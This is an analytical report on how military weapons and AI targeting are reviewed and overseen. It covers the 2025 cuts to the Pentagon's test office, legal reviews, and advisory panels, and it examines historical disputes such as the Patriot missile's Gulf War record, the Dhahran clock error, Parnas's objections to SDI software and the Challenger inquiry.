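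Critics disagree about what the directive should cover. Human Rights Watch (2023) accepted that the 2023 version showed the Pentagon was serious about having a process, but considered it an inadequate response to the ethical and legal problems of these weapons. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the definition should include the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike. Under the current rules, a program that recommends a hundred targets to an officer may not need senior review, as long as the officer approves each one. If the officer has ten seconds for each target, the software heavily influences who gets attacked.

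### Why Congress created a separate test office

Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) in 1983. *Fact Sheet*, by the campaign group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), traces the decision to M16 rifle malfunctions in Vietnam and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun's embarrassingly bad test performance. In 1986, after unrealistic tests of the Bradley fighting vehicle, Congress also made the office responsible for live-fire testing, which examines how well vehicles and crews survive being hit.

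The services still run most of the trials. For programmes on its oversight list, DOT&E approves the test plans, checks that the trials follow them, and assesses the results itself. The director reports to the Secretary of Defense without going through the officials who buy weapons, and sends reports to Congress. The secretary can add comments, but can't quietly soften a report before legislators see it. These reporting rules raise r in the earlier probability model, the chance that reviewers report a problem they have recognised.

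The director cannot block a weapon's production, though. By law, a major programme cannot move into full production until the director has reported on its operational tests, but it can go ahead even if the report is damning. The office's influence depends on senior officials or legislators reading the report and caring about it. The president appoints the director, with the Senate's consent, and can dismiss them.

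### The cuts of May 2025

Hegseth ordered cuts in May 2025 to DOT&E, which had 94 staff (82 civilians and 12 military personnel). Military Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon’s testing office in half, appoints new leader* (2025) reports that he reduced it to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, and gave it seven days to end all contractor support. He also replaced the acting director.

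Later accounts give different figures, mainly because some count current staff and others count authorised positions. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, published its findings in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), and Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) gives further details from them.

| Measure | Before | After |
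| --- | --- | --- |
| Staff in post, civilian and military | 94 | 46 (planned) |
| Authorised civilian positions | 126 | 30 ordered; 45 by September 2025 |
| Programmes with oversight of operational testing, according to POGO | 251 | 152 |
| All programmes on the oversight list, according to GAO | 265 in fiscal 2024 | 173 in fiscal 2025 |

The shorter list did not fully make up for the loss of staff. By GAO's figures, the office went from about 2.1 programmes per civilian position to about 3.8. This is only a rough guide to workload, because some positions are administrative and the office had also relied on contractors. But the staff who assess individual programmes also told GAO they had been given more programmes, or programmes outside their expertise. A stoppage on one support contract also disrupted their access to test data for about two months.

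Some programmes left the list for reasons other than the cuts. GAO found that some had finished testing, some had merged with others, and the Pentagon had cancelled some. In other cases DOT&E decided that oversight was no longer necessary. The Army's new XM7 rifle was among the programmes that lost operational oversight. Critics noticed this decision because problems with an earlier rifle had helped lead to the office's creation.

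Hegseth justified the reorganisation by citing an internal review that had found redundant and non-essential functions not required by law, which he said slowed the delivery of weapons. The Pentagon also expected to save more than $300 million a year. According to Defense-Aerospace's *Pentagon Restructures Testing Office and Oversight List, Prompting Questions Over XM7 Testing* (2025), supporters argued that the services do most of the testing anyway and that DOT&E could still step in on selected programmes.

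In November 2025, Hegseth announced wider changes to how the Pentagon buys weapons, saying, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." The idea is that the military should accept more failed purchases so that troops don't go without equipment they need. The argument is serious because soldiers can die waiting for a weapon as well as from using a bad one. But it supports fielding weapons early more than it supports employing fewer people to find their flaws, although reviewers can cause delays.

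By August 2026 DOT&E had removed all its public reports from its website, and readers now need a Defense Department access card. Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) notes that the law requires the office to publish online the annual reports it sends to Congress. An official said the reports were removed because adversaries could use AI to build detailed profiles of American weaknesses from them. That risk might justify withholding some details from future reports, but it is a weaker reason for removing reports that had been public for years, because foreign intelligence agencies have probably kept copies.

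### Have the cuts affected AI systems?

There is no public evidence that the cuts have let a faulty AI weapon reach troops. GAO found an increased risk of weapons arriving with undocumented shortfalls but identified no confirmed cases.

There is reasonable evidence that the office has less capacity to examine AI. The reorganisation abolished a directorate whose work included emerging technologies, though it also created a unit for cyber. As of February 2026, only 15 of roughly 110 active projects on the Pentagon's "middle tier" route were on the oversight list. These projects skip some of the usual steps to reach troops sooner, which makes the route attractive for fast-changing technology. DOT&E's formal mandate does not cover the route, and its staff told GAO that the services could use it to avoid testing that the law would otherwise require. Congress gave the office $10.6 million in fiscal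 2024 specifically to expand its oversight of such projects.

The best recent evidence about military AI projects comes from a separate GAO study, published in October 2026. GAO surveyed one official from each of ten AI projects, out of more than 300 at the Pentagon. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) summarises the answers. Four officials said their project's requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor their system continuously after deployment. Six said their teams had identified risks in using the system in operations, which is partly reassuring because it shows that those teams had looked for risks.

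Ten projects are too few to represent 300, and some were at an early stage. The study also did not measure the effect of the test office's cuts. It did find a similar shortage in the Responsible AI Division, which helps teach staff about the principles. The division had permission in 2023 to hire ten people but had filled only three posts by February 2026.

Most other claims about the effect on AI are predictions. Schmidt and Guertin (2025), in *The Pentagon’s Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma*, warn that AI can behave unpredictably or give confident wrong answers, and that flaws nobody tests for may surface only in combat. They also expect the cuts to slow AI adoption, because commanders hesitate to rely on systems whose limits they don't know. Both men used to run DOT&E, so they know the work well but may overvalue it. A former senior defence official quoted in Defense One's *New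 Pentagon science-and-innovation board arrives as administration cuts research funding* thought the reduction was not a problem in itself, and that the services cared more than a Pentagon office would about protecting their own members from unsafe AI.

Outsiders are unlikely to know soon whether weapons are getting worse. An office with fewer staff will probably document fewer flaws either way, and its reports are no longer public.

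### Legal reviews and software that changes

Lawyers reviewing a new weapon under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I assess whether its use would break international law "in some or all circumstances". They ask whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether its users can direct it at military targets and limit its effects. They also consider the circumstances of its use, since our hypothetical drone might be lawful in an empty desert but unlawful in a city, where it could mistake a bus for a troop carrier.

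The United States has not ratified the protocol, but the Pentagon has required legal reviews of weapons since the 1970s. Even when the Deputy Secretary grants a waiver for urgent military need under Directive 3000.09, the legal review is still required. On paper, this gives lawyers one of the stronger positions in the process, but they work for the department whose weapons they review. Defense One reports that the administration replaced several of the military's top lawyers in February 2025, and has sidelined others on controversial decisions. Their successors may be just as honest, but they know they could be replaced too.

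Few states publish the results of these reviews. Article 36 does not require them to, and an enemy could learn from a full review how a weapon performs and where it fails. Governments also like to keep legal advice confidential, partly because anyone who later accused them of a war crime could cite a published doubt. Outsiders can check whether a state has a review procedure, but they usually can't find out how many weapons it has rejected.

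AI makes legal review harder because software can change after the lawyers have approved it. An update that helps a drone find tanks at night might also make it more likely to attack ambulances. The 2023 directive requires new tests after changes to an autonomous weapon, and a new senior approval if its algorithms, targets or surroundings change substantially. Someone still has to decide which changes are substantial, and a small change to the code can have a large effect on the weapon's behaviour.

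Repeating the tests properly could take a lot of work. To be 95% confident that a drone makes a certain mistake in fewer than 1% of attacks, testers would need about 299 trials without a single mistake. If they can run only 30 trials after each update, a perfect score rules out only error rates above roughly 9.5%. Simulation can provide many more trials, but they are useful only if the simulated battlefield is realistic in the ways that matter. Lawyers could also approve a system for specified places and targets, with a minimum level of performance. Any update that failed to meet those terms would automatically lose its approval, but the lawyers would still depend on the testers to notice the failure.

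### Pressure to approve weapons quickly

A recent order on defences against drones gives reviewers less time. Hegseth signed it on 28 September 2026, and ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* sets out its terms. Lawyers should complete a review of a counter-drone weapon within ten days of receiving the information they need. A military service may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates a new risk. An official who rejects a request must sign an explanation, which goes to the joint task force in charge of counter-drone work. Vincent (2026), *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reports that Hegseth issued a "corrected copy" in November, so some of these terms may have changed.

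There is a good case for speed, because drones are already killing soldiers and a weapon that shoots down other machines usually raises fewer legal problems than one that attacks people. Written reasons for a refusal could also help later reviewers, as the nuclear regulator's written decisions do. But if officials have to justify every refusal to people whose job is to field the weapons, and can approve a request without explanation, they have an incentive to approve.

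The Pentagon is also planning an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring its scattered drone programmes together. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command's organisers want it to start operating by 1 October 2027. A Senate bill would create a similar command with its own authority to conduct operational tests (National Law Review, *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*). Under the bill, the people testing a drone would answer to a commander whose success depended on fielding drones. Existing test agencies have a similar conflict of interest because they belong to the services that buy the weapons, but the new arrangement would make outside oversight by DOT&E more important.

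A company that supplies AI can sometimes object too. Arms Control Today reports that the Pentagon took coercive action against Anthropic in February and March 2026, after the company refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. In his June memorandum, Trump told agencies to make sure that no company could block or disable AI that the military relied on. The government can reasonably argue that elected leaders, not suppliers, should decide how to fight a war. But a developer often knows best where its model fails, and it may be less willing to tell the Pentagon that a model is not ready if it fears losing its contracts.

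### Advisory bodies in the United States, Britain and France

None of the three bodies in the table can stop a weapon, but advisory panels can question a whole class of weapons instead of judging one system at a time.

| Body | Members | Task | What the public sees |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US Science, Technology and Innovation Board | Defence scientists and private-sector experts | Advises the Pentagon on science and technology, including autonomy | Unclear whether it will hold public meetings |
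| UK defence ministry's AI ethics panel | Officials and outside experts, with a senior civil servant in the chair | Advises on the ministry's AI ethics policy | A 2022 policy paper names its members and outlines its work |
| French defence ethics committee | 18 people appointed by the defence minister | Gives opinions on ethical questions raised by military technology | Published opinions, including one on autonomous weapons |

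The Pentagon created the American board in early 2026 by merging the Defense Innovation Board and the Defense Science Board. Defense One reports that the Innovation Board held public meetings and the Science Board met in private, and that a Pentagon spokesperson did not respond when asked which practice the new board would follow.

The Defense Innovation Board proposed ethical principles for military AI, and the Pentagon adopted them in 2020. But the department's AI strategy of January 2026 does not mention them, and it requires officials to put language allowing "any lawful use" into contracts for AI services. An advisory board has no way to make new leaders follow advice that their predecessors accepted.

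Britain's panel is more specialised, but outsiders have had trouble judging its influence. In 2023 a House of Lords committee on AI in weapons asked the ministry to be much more open about the panel's advice, including by publishing its minutes. Without them, outsiders can't tell whether the panel changed a policy or simply approved it. A panel chaired by a senior ministry official is also unlikely to embarrass the ministry often.

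The French committee publishes the most, so outsiders can examine its reasoning. In its 2021 opinion on autonomy in lethal weapons, the committee rejected fully autonomous weapons but accepted, under conditions, weapons that make some decisions themselves within limits set by a commander. The opinion is only weak evidence of independence because the defence minister had already said publicly that France would not let a fully autonomous machine decide who lives or dies. A published opinion against a weapon the minister wanted would be much stronger evidence.

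### Inquiries into AI-assisted targeting

No official inquiry into AI-assisted targeting appears to have published its findings in 2025 or 2026. The nearest case is a Pentagon investigation of a strike that killed an estimated 120 children at an elementary school next to a naval base in Minab, Iran. The Pentagon announced the investigation a few weeks before it revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report. The public record does not make clear whether AI helped select the target.

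The revised doctrine says that a human currently starts each action, but it anticipates systems in which AI starts actions while a human monitors them. It warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but does not supply them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously and that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions.

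The public cannot easily check the official's statement against the doctrine, because the current version is unclassified but unpublished and the latest public version dates from 2018. Defense One reports that the Pentagon has also greatly reduced its inspector general's office, one of the bodies that might otherwise investigate a disputed strike. To find out whether a human was really in control, investigators would need to know what the software recommended, what the officer could see, how long the officer had to decide, and how often officers rejected the software's recommendations.

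## What happened when operators and scientists disputed official weapons reviews?

Critics of the Patriot air-defence missile and of President Reagan's planned missile shield got a public hearing but not the data or tests that could have settled the argument. The Patriot disputes are relevant to military AI because the system's computer identified targets and could fire automatically under a crew's supervision.

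### The Patriot's success rate in the 1991 Gulf War

Iraq fired Scud missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia in January and February 1991, and American forces tried to shoot them down with Patriot missiles. On 15 February, President George H. W. Bush visited Raytheon, the Patriot's manufacturer, and said Patriots had intercepted 41 of the 42 Scuds they engaged, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *New US House Committee Report Will Say Patriot Missile Failed* (1992).

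The official success rate then fell to 96% in March 1991, 69% in May and 59% in April 1992, according to *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999), a review that grew out of an American Physical Society panel. The 59% combined a claimed 70% in Saudi Arabia, where Patriots engaged about 28 Scuds, with 40% in Israel, where they engaged about 16. The Army was therefore claiming success against about 26 of the roughly 44 Scuds. It believed that Patriots had destroyed or disabled the warhead in 22 of those cases, and had deflected it or weakened its explosion in the other four.

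The Army had little data to support any of these rates. The Patriot had no built-in data recorder, and *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by GAO (then the General Accounting Office), explains that American commanders did not use portable recorders because they feared the recorders would shut the system down. Crews could press a button to print some tracking data, but rarely did so under attack.

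The Patriot system's computer could display a "probable kill" even if the missile had exploded six times too far from the Scud to have a good chance of destroying it, according to the House Committee on Governmental Operations' *Performance of the Patriot Missile in the Gulf War* (1992). The committee also found that crews had fired at least 45% of the 158 Patriots at debris or false targets, partly because the Iraqi Scuds tended to break up in flight.

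### Postol's challenge and the 1992 hearing

Theodore Postol, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), published the first major challenge in the winter of 1991–92. He found that Scuds had done more damage in Israel after the Patriots arrived than before. The difference was small enough to be due to chance, but it was hard to reconcile with a 96% success rate. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scud War, Round Two* quotes him calling the effort "a nearly total failure".

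In the spring of 1992 the Defense Investigative Service, which protected military secrets held by contractors, told Postol that his article contained classified information. He replied that he had used only public sources. A scientist whose work depended on a security clearance might well have dropped the subject.

Postol testified before a House subcommittee on 7 April 1992, alongside GAO, the Army and Raytheon. At the start of that year, the Army claimed that the Patriot had a success rate of about 70%. Davis (1992), in *Operation Desert Storm*, gave GAO's findings on the two main documents behind that claim. One was a spreadsheet that staff had compiled from telephone calls to keep themselves informed during the war. In several places it showed Patriots destroying more warheads than Iraq had launched missiles. The other was a draft report by a single engineer, who had spent 24 days in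 Saudi Arabia and covered only about a third of the engagements there. He usually reached the impact sites days or weeks late, and he assumed that a Patriot had destroyed the warhead unless someone had found damage on the ground, even though some units had not looked for any.

Steven Hildreth of the Congressional Research Service had also examined the Army's files. In *Evaluation of U.S. Army Assessment of Patriot Antitactical Missile Effectiveness* (1992), he found printed tracking data for only about 20% of the warheads the Army claimed to have destroyed. He testified that, by the Army's own method, Patriots might have destroyed one warhead.

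The Army had withdrawn the 70% assessment before the hearing, so GAO and Hildreth were criticising a version it no longer defended. In the new analysis, which produced the 59% figure, the Army still described "a miracle performance". It acknowledged that it had no scientific proof of success, but argued that it had been fighting a war, not running a test range. That reasonably excuses the missing data, but it does not justify announcing precise success rates.

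Charles Zraket, a defence engineer, made a better argument for the Army's side. He said a Scud warhead could demolish most houses, so the limited damage suggested that something had been stopping the warheads. The committee replied that many Scuds had landed in the desert, in the sea or in thinly populated areas. Some Scuds that no Patriot had engaged also broke up and landed as duds. If a Patriot had been nearby, the Army would have counted this as evidence of success.

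GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992), which assessed the Army's new analysis that September, found strong evidence of a destroyed or disabled warhead in about 9% of engagements, or roughly four Scuds. Strong evidence included a recovered Scud with Patriot fragments or fragment holes in it. The Army was confident of success in another 16%, but its evidence there was weaker, such as data showing only that a Patriot had come close. The 9% is the share of engagements in which the Army could support its claim well, not an estimate of how many warheads the Patriots destroyed, because some successes may have left no trace.

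The Army's reviewers were not independent either. Nine officials from the Patriot programme and related offices carried out the assessment with help from Raytheon, which the Army had paid $520,000 for its analysis. The government also had political reasons to present the Patriot as a success. It had sent Patriots to Israel partly to discourage Israel from entering the war, as *Placebo Defense* describes. They could serve that purpose as long as Israelis believed they worked.

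### What the television tapes could show

Television crews had filmed many of the engagements, so outsiders had evidence outside the Army's control. Postol (1992) told the hearing that his tapes covered roughly 30% of the engagements. He and George Lewis, also at MIT, later extended the analysis to about two-thirds.

The tapes could identify a wide miss, although they could not distinguish a hit from a near miss. The cameras took 30 frames a second, and a Scud high in the atmosphere travelled about 2 kilometres a second, so it moved about 67 metres between frames. If the flash of an exploding Patriot first appeared about 200 metres behind the Scud, the Patriot could have exploded up to one frame earlier, when the Scud was up to 67 metres closer. The real gap was therefore at least about 130 metres, and a Patriot had to explode within 5 to 10 metres to be lethal.

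Postol and Lewis counted 24 clear misses in 32 intercept attempts. In the other eight, the flash hid the Scud, so they looked at what happened next, such as an explosion on the ground. Including tapes that showed only part of the action, they assessed 29 engagements and found 28 failures, one case they could not score and no destroyed warheads.

Peter Zimmerman, a physicist at a Washington think tank, had used charts and tapes from Raytheon at the hearing to argue that ordinary video would almost always show the Patriot exploding too late. The Army's White Sands test range also dismissed the video evidence. GAO reported in *Postol's Video Analysis* (October 1992) that experts from industry, universities and government agreed that the videos could not support conclusions about hits and misses. But GAO did not analyse the videos itself, and some of the people it interviewed had helped make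 and test the Patriot.

Sullivan and colleagues later reviewed these objections. They agreed that the cameras were slow and the pictures flat, but found that Postol and Lewis had allowed for both problems. White Sands had mostly used edited news broadcasts, which left out useful footage. Another objection was that the bright object on the tapes might not be the warhead. Postol and Lewis had found that the object took about 12 seconds on average to fall after an intercept attempt, which is about right for a warhead. An empty fuel tank would have taken 25 to 50 seconds.

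The reviewers could also test the Army's classified scores without seeing them. A 59% success rate implies 18 failures in 44 engagements, but Postol and Lewis counted at least 26, even after removing possible duplicates. The two counts conflict even if Patriots succeeded in every engagement that the cameras missed. Counting only the 19 failures with a ground explosion or extensive damage nearly removes the conflict, but only if Patriots succeeded in almost all of the other 25 engagements.

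| Date | Who | Finding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| February 1991 | President Bush | 41 of 42 Scuds intercepted (98%) |
| March 1991 | Army | 96% success |
| May 1991 | Army | 69% success |
| April 1992 | Army | 59% success, with high confidence in 25% |
| September 1992 | GAO | Strong evidence in about 9% of engagements |
| 1993 and later | Postol and Lewis | No destroyed warheads in 29 engagements |

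The physicists reviewed the method but did not repeat the measurements. One of them, O'Dean Judd of Los Alamos National Laboratory, had reservations about identifying the bright object as the warhead, although he accepted the overall conclusions. Robert Stein, who worked for Raytheon, published a long reply with Kantelis and Zimmerman, *Response to Science & Global Security Article* (1999), in the same volume.

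The American Physical Society offered in March 1994 to compare the tapes with the Army's classified data. The Pentagon declined in May, saying another review would not add significantly to its understanding. The public record therefore supports Postol's view that the Patriot performed very badly, but does not establish that the missile destroyed no warheads. Moshe Arens, Israel's defence minister in 1991, later said that Patriots had intercepted at most one Scud over Israel. His statement is useful support for Postol because Israel had searched for ground damage more systematically than American forces had in Saudi Arabia.

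### The clock error at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991 a Scud hit an American barracks near Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, killing 28 soldiers. The Patriot battery guarding the nearby air base did not fire. By May, Army investigators had blamed a computer failure, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*. GAO then checked their explanation by examining the code.

The Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second. To predict where a Scud would be next, the computer converted this count into seconds using numbers only 24 binary digits long. Binary numbers cannot express one-tenth exactly, just as decimals cannot express one-third exactly, so the computer lost about 0.000000095 seconds on every tenth. After 100 hours, or 3.6 million tenths, the error was about 0.34 seconds. At about 2,000 metres a second, a Scud travels 687 metres in that time, so the radar was searching the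 wrong part of the sky.

| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift in the search area (metres) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

Two weeks earlier, on 11 February, the Patriot Project Office, which maintained the software, had received data from Israeli commanders, who did use data recorders. The data showed that the search area had shifted by 20% after eight hours. The system would lose a Scud once the shift reached 50%. Because the error grew steadily, the office could have worked out that this would happen after about 20 hours (8 × 50 ÷ 20), but GAO found that Army officials did not use the data to calculate a limit.

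They corrected the software and released the new version on 16 February, but they assumed that other crews were not running their systems for eight hours or more at a time. The Army had designed the Patriot to move often and run for only a few hours in one place, but batteries in the Gulf stayed put to guard airfields and cities. On 21 February the office warned crews about "very long run times" without saying how long was too long. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours when the Scud arrived. The new software reached the battery the next day.

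Crews could have reset the clock by turning the computer off and on again, which took 60 to 90 seconds. The warning had reached the people who could rewrite the software, but the people who could restart the computer never got the number they needed. (Restarting it might not have saved the soldiers, given how badly Patriots performed even when they did fire.)

People have argued much less about the cause of this failure than about the success rate. GAO could inspect the code and repeat the calculation, and Army officials generally agreed with its facts.

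### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Army improved the Patriot before the 2003 invasion of Iraq and claimed a perfect intercept record in that war. In *Patriot Hype, Patriot Reality* (2003), Victoria Samson of the Center for Defense Information called this "a wild twisting of the facts", pointing out that the Army's own report listed 23 Iraqi launches but only nine intercepts. The Army's claim makes more sense if it covers only dangerous missiles, since crews have no reason to fire at one that will land harmlessly. The Wilson Quarterly's *A Chink in the Armor* (2004), which summarises an article by the analyst Dennis Gormley, says that Patriots destroyed all nine ballistic missiles that posed a serious threat.

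Both ways of counting leave out friendly aircraft. On 23 March a Patriot shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing its crew, Kevin Main and David Williams. The next day an American F-16 pilot fired at a radar that seemed to be targeting him and hit a Patriot battery, but nobody was hurt. On 2 April Patriots shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, Nathan White.

A British board of inquiry published a summary of its findings on the Tornado in May 2004. The Patriot's computer had classified the descending aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. The Patriot crew believed it was coming straight for them and had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The Tornado had not answered the battery's electronic identification signal, probably because its transponder had failed without the aircrew knowing.

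The board put only part of the blame on the crew. The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide, and narrower criteria based on Iraq's known weapons might have excluded the Tornado. The battery had little information from other units because its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew's training had concentrated on recognising general threats, with little on spotting false alarms. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

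The Defense Science Board, then a Pentagon advisory body, reviewed the Patriot's performance across the whole war. In a short summary published in January 2005, its task force judged the Patriot a substantial success against missiles but found serious faults in the identification system, in communication between units, and in the way crews worked with the computer. The Patriot's procedures were largely automatic, which suited defence against heavy missile attack. In Iraq, however, allied aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriots engaged only nine missiles. With that many sorties, mistaking just one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile would produce about four false targets. The task force wanted crews to have more control.

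John Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, studied why crews had trusted the computer so readily. Automation had changed their job from operating the weapon to supervising it, and people are bad at watching for rare mistakes in a machine that usually works. The Army had also trained crews mainly through routine drills. Hawley argued that supervisors of an automated weapon need more expertise than ordinary operators, because they must recognise when the computer is wrong and may have only seconds to act. Requiring a human to approve each shot offers little protection if that person has no good reason to doubt the computer.

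The British board's account best explains what happened to the Tornado, while the task force and Hawley better explain why similar mistakes could happen elsewhere. The computer misclassified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile and, ten days later, the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, so correcting only the criteria behind the first error would not have saved White. The task force and Hawley both worked within the defence establishment but criticised its equipment and training, which makes their findings more persuasive than a report that blamed only a few junior operators.

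The military had received earlier warnings. The task force noted that the identification system had also performed poorly in many training exercises, and it was puzzled that nobody had gathered the support to fix it. Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017) describes signs of trouble with target classification in tests long before the war. Exercise staff and testers had apparently reported the problems, but fixing the identification system required several services to pay for and coordinate changes, so each could leave the problem to the others.

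After the deaths, a senior air-defence commander asked for the study that Hawley led, and the Army began to revise its training. In 2017 Hawley was still warning that crews needed much deeper preparation. He had access to the Army's operators and the authority to study them, but he could not make the Army keep paying for the remedy.

### Parnas and the missile shield of 1985

In March 1983 President Reagan called for research into a defence that would make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". The resulting programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), would need software to track thousands of objects, tell warheads from decoys and aim weapons at the warheads. A Pentagon study had warned that this software would be harder to produce than any before it. The programme's managers set up a panel on computing, later known as the Eastport Study Group.

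One of its members was David Parnas, a leading software engineer at the University of Victoria in Canada, who had long experience as a consultant to the US Navy. He resigned on 28 June 1985, after one meeting, and gave up a fee of $1,000 a day. He explained his reasons in a set of short essays that appeared in American Scientist as *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*. His main premises were:

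1. **Software does not fail gradually.** If a bridge holds a light load and a heavy one, engineers can usually assume that it will hold the loads in between. A program can work for two inputs and fail for one between them, so programmers need extensive testing and real use to find the errors.
2. **Nobody could know the targets in advance.** The programmers would have to guess how Soviet missiles and decoys would behave.
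3. **The network would be under attack.** Nobody could predict which computers, sensors and communication links would still work during the battle.
4. **Realistic testing was impossible.** Nobody could stage a full nuclear attack to see whether the system worked.
5. **There would be no time for repairs.** A battle would be over too quickly for programmers to find an error and fix it.
6. **The computers would face strict deadlines.** A correct answer that came too late would be useless, and the programmers could not predict the heaviest workload.
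7. **The parts would keep changing.** Each sensor and weapon would have complicated software of its own, which its makers would revise over time.

Parnas also found the available remedies inadequate. Mathematical verification, for example, can prove that a program meets its specification, but nobody knew enough about a future attack to write the right specification. He concluded that nobody could have good reason to trust the finished software, which is easier to defend than the claim that it would certainly fail.

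The Eastport group reached the opposite conclusion in December 1985, judging the computing feasible with technology that could be available within several years, provided SDI changed its approach. It agreed with Parnas that the designs then under consideration were bad. Contractors had chosen the weapons and sensors first and left the software to be designed around them. The panel preferred many separate battle groups that could each fight with little help from the others. Programmers could then write and test smaller pieces, and the failure of one would not disable the rest. Two battle groups might waste shots on the same missile, but the panel considered this acceptable in return for simpler software.

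Parnas replied that the battle groups would still need to share information to follow missiles and recognise decoys. They might also share mistakes. If each of three groups has a 10% chance of failing and they fail independently, the chance that all three fail is 0.1%. If they run the same faulty program and meet the same unexpected decoy, that chance could be close to 10%. The Eastport plan therefore depended on how independent the groups were, which nobody could measure before the groups existed.

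Both sides had interests in the outcome. The remaining panel members were advising a programme that paid them and might fund research in their field. Parnas had publicly staked his reputation on his objection. He could afford to resign because he had a secure university post, which most employees of a weapons contractor do not have. The programme published the panel's report and some members debated him in public, so outsiders could compare the arguments without access to secrets.

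In 1988 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment largely sided with Parnas. Based on expert judgement rather than a test, it saw a significant chance that the software would fail catastrophically the first time it was needed in a war. The government later scaled back its plans and never built the full shield, so nobody knows whether the Eastport design would have worked.

The Patriot's clock error at Dhahran was the kind of fault that worried Parnas, because it appeared only when crews used a working system in an unexpected way. The Army also changed the Patriot's software six times during the Gulf conflict. Both facts give some indirect support to his premise that programmers need real use to find errors. Each change meant shutting a battery down for at least an hour or two, which indirectly supports his point about time, since the commanders of a missile shield could not have paused a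 nuclear attack for repairs.

The nine intercepts in 2003 show that software can direct a successful defence against a few missiles. They are weak evidence against Parnas's argument, which concerned a far larger attack by an enemy trying to confuse the system.

### Data, replication and access to crews

The dispute over the Patriot's success rate lasted so long because the Army kept its score for each engagement secret. Sullivan and colleagues suggested releasing those scores, with the Army's level of confidence in each, even if the underlying data had to stay classified. Anyone with the tapes could then have checked the engagements one by one. None of the officials involved had claimed that they needed a closed session to explain their findings, although some details of a weapon's performance would help an enemy.

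Replication worked best when outsiders had either the original material, as GAO did with the Patriot's code, or evidence of their own, as Postol and Lewis did with the television tapes. When a targeting program recommends the wrong building, outsiders may have nothing comparable to film, so reviewers would depend much more on the military's records. Sullivan and colleagues concluded that a weapon's programme office and manufacturer should never be the only ones to study its performance in war.

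Reviewers also need to talk to crews, but interviews alone can mislead them. The Patriot crews of 1991 reported successes in good faith because their screens showed them. Hildreth gives another example from 1988, when the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. Officers disagreed with the ship's recordings about whether the aircraft was climbing or descending. One operator had pressed the wrong button 23 times and remembered pressing the right one a few times. Investigators would do better to review the recordings with the crew, who can explain what they saw and why they believed it.

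Sullivan and colleagues proposed posting technical staff with new weapons to collect data during combat, since crews are too busy fighting to do it. These staff could also pass warnings in both directions. At Dhahran, they might have told the Project Office how long the battery had been running, or asked what "very long" meant. They would still need someone obliged to answer them, which a formal dissent procedure can provide.

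These three cases are included because they became public disputes, so they cannot show how often official weapons reviews fail. Accurate reviews that nobody challenged, and faulty ones whose critics kept quiet, would be much less likely to attract attention. The cases also cannot show how often critics are right, because people have less reason to remember critics whose warnings proved wrong.

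## Which inquiry rules have helped outsiders believe the result?

The best-supported rules let an inquiry's members gather their own evidence and publish their disagreements. The four inquiries in the table aren't enough to prove that any single rule persuaded outsiders, because all four also had distinguished leading members and three of the inquiries followed disasters that most of the country had heard about.

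| Inquiry | What it examined | Who set it up | Who ran it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rogers Commission, 1986 | Loss of the space shuttle Challenger and its crew of seven | President Reagan | William Rogers, a former Secretary of State, and 12 other members |
| Columbia board, 2003 | Loss of the space shuttle Columbia and its crew of seven | NASA, the US space agency | Harold Gehman, a retired admiral, and 12 other members |
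| Drell panel, 1990 | Safety of US nuclear weapons | The House Armed Services Committee | The physicists Sidney Drell, John Foster and Charles Townes |
| Nimrod Review, 2007–09 | Loss of a British spy plane and its crew of 14 | The UK defence secretary | Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister |

### Challenger: the engineers and Feynman

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986 because hot gas had escaped through a rubber seal, called an O-ring, in a booster rocket. On 3 February, President Reagan issued an executive order creating the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, better known as the Rogers Commission after its chairman, William Rogers.

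Rogers said early on that he did not want to be unfairly critical of NASA. At a closed session on 10 February, Allan McDonald, an engineer at the booster manufacturer Morton Thiokol, interrupted to say that the company had at first recommended against launching. Its engineers feared that the cold would stiffen the seals, but its managers reversed the recommendation after NASA objected. Within a week, Rogers announced that the decision to launch might have been flawed and asked NASA to exclude everyone involved in that decision from its own investigation.

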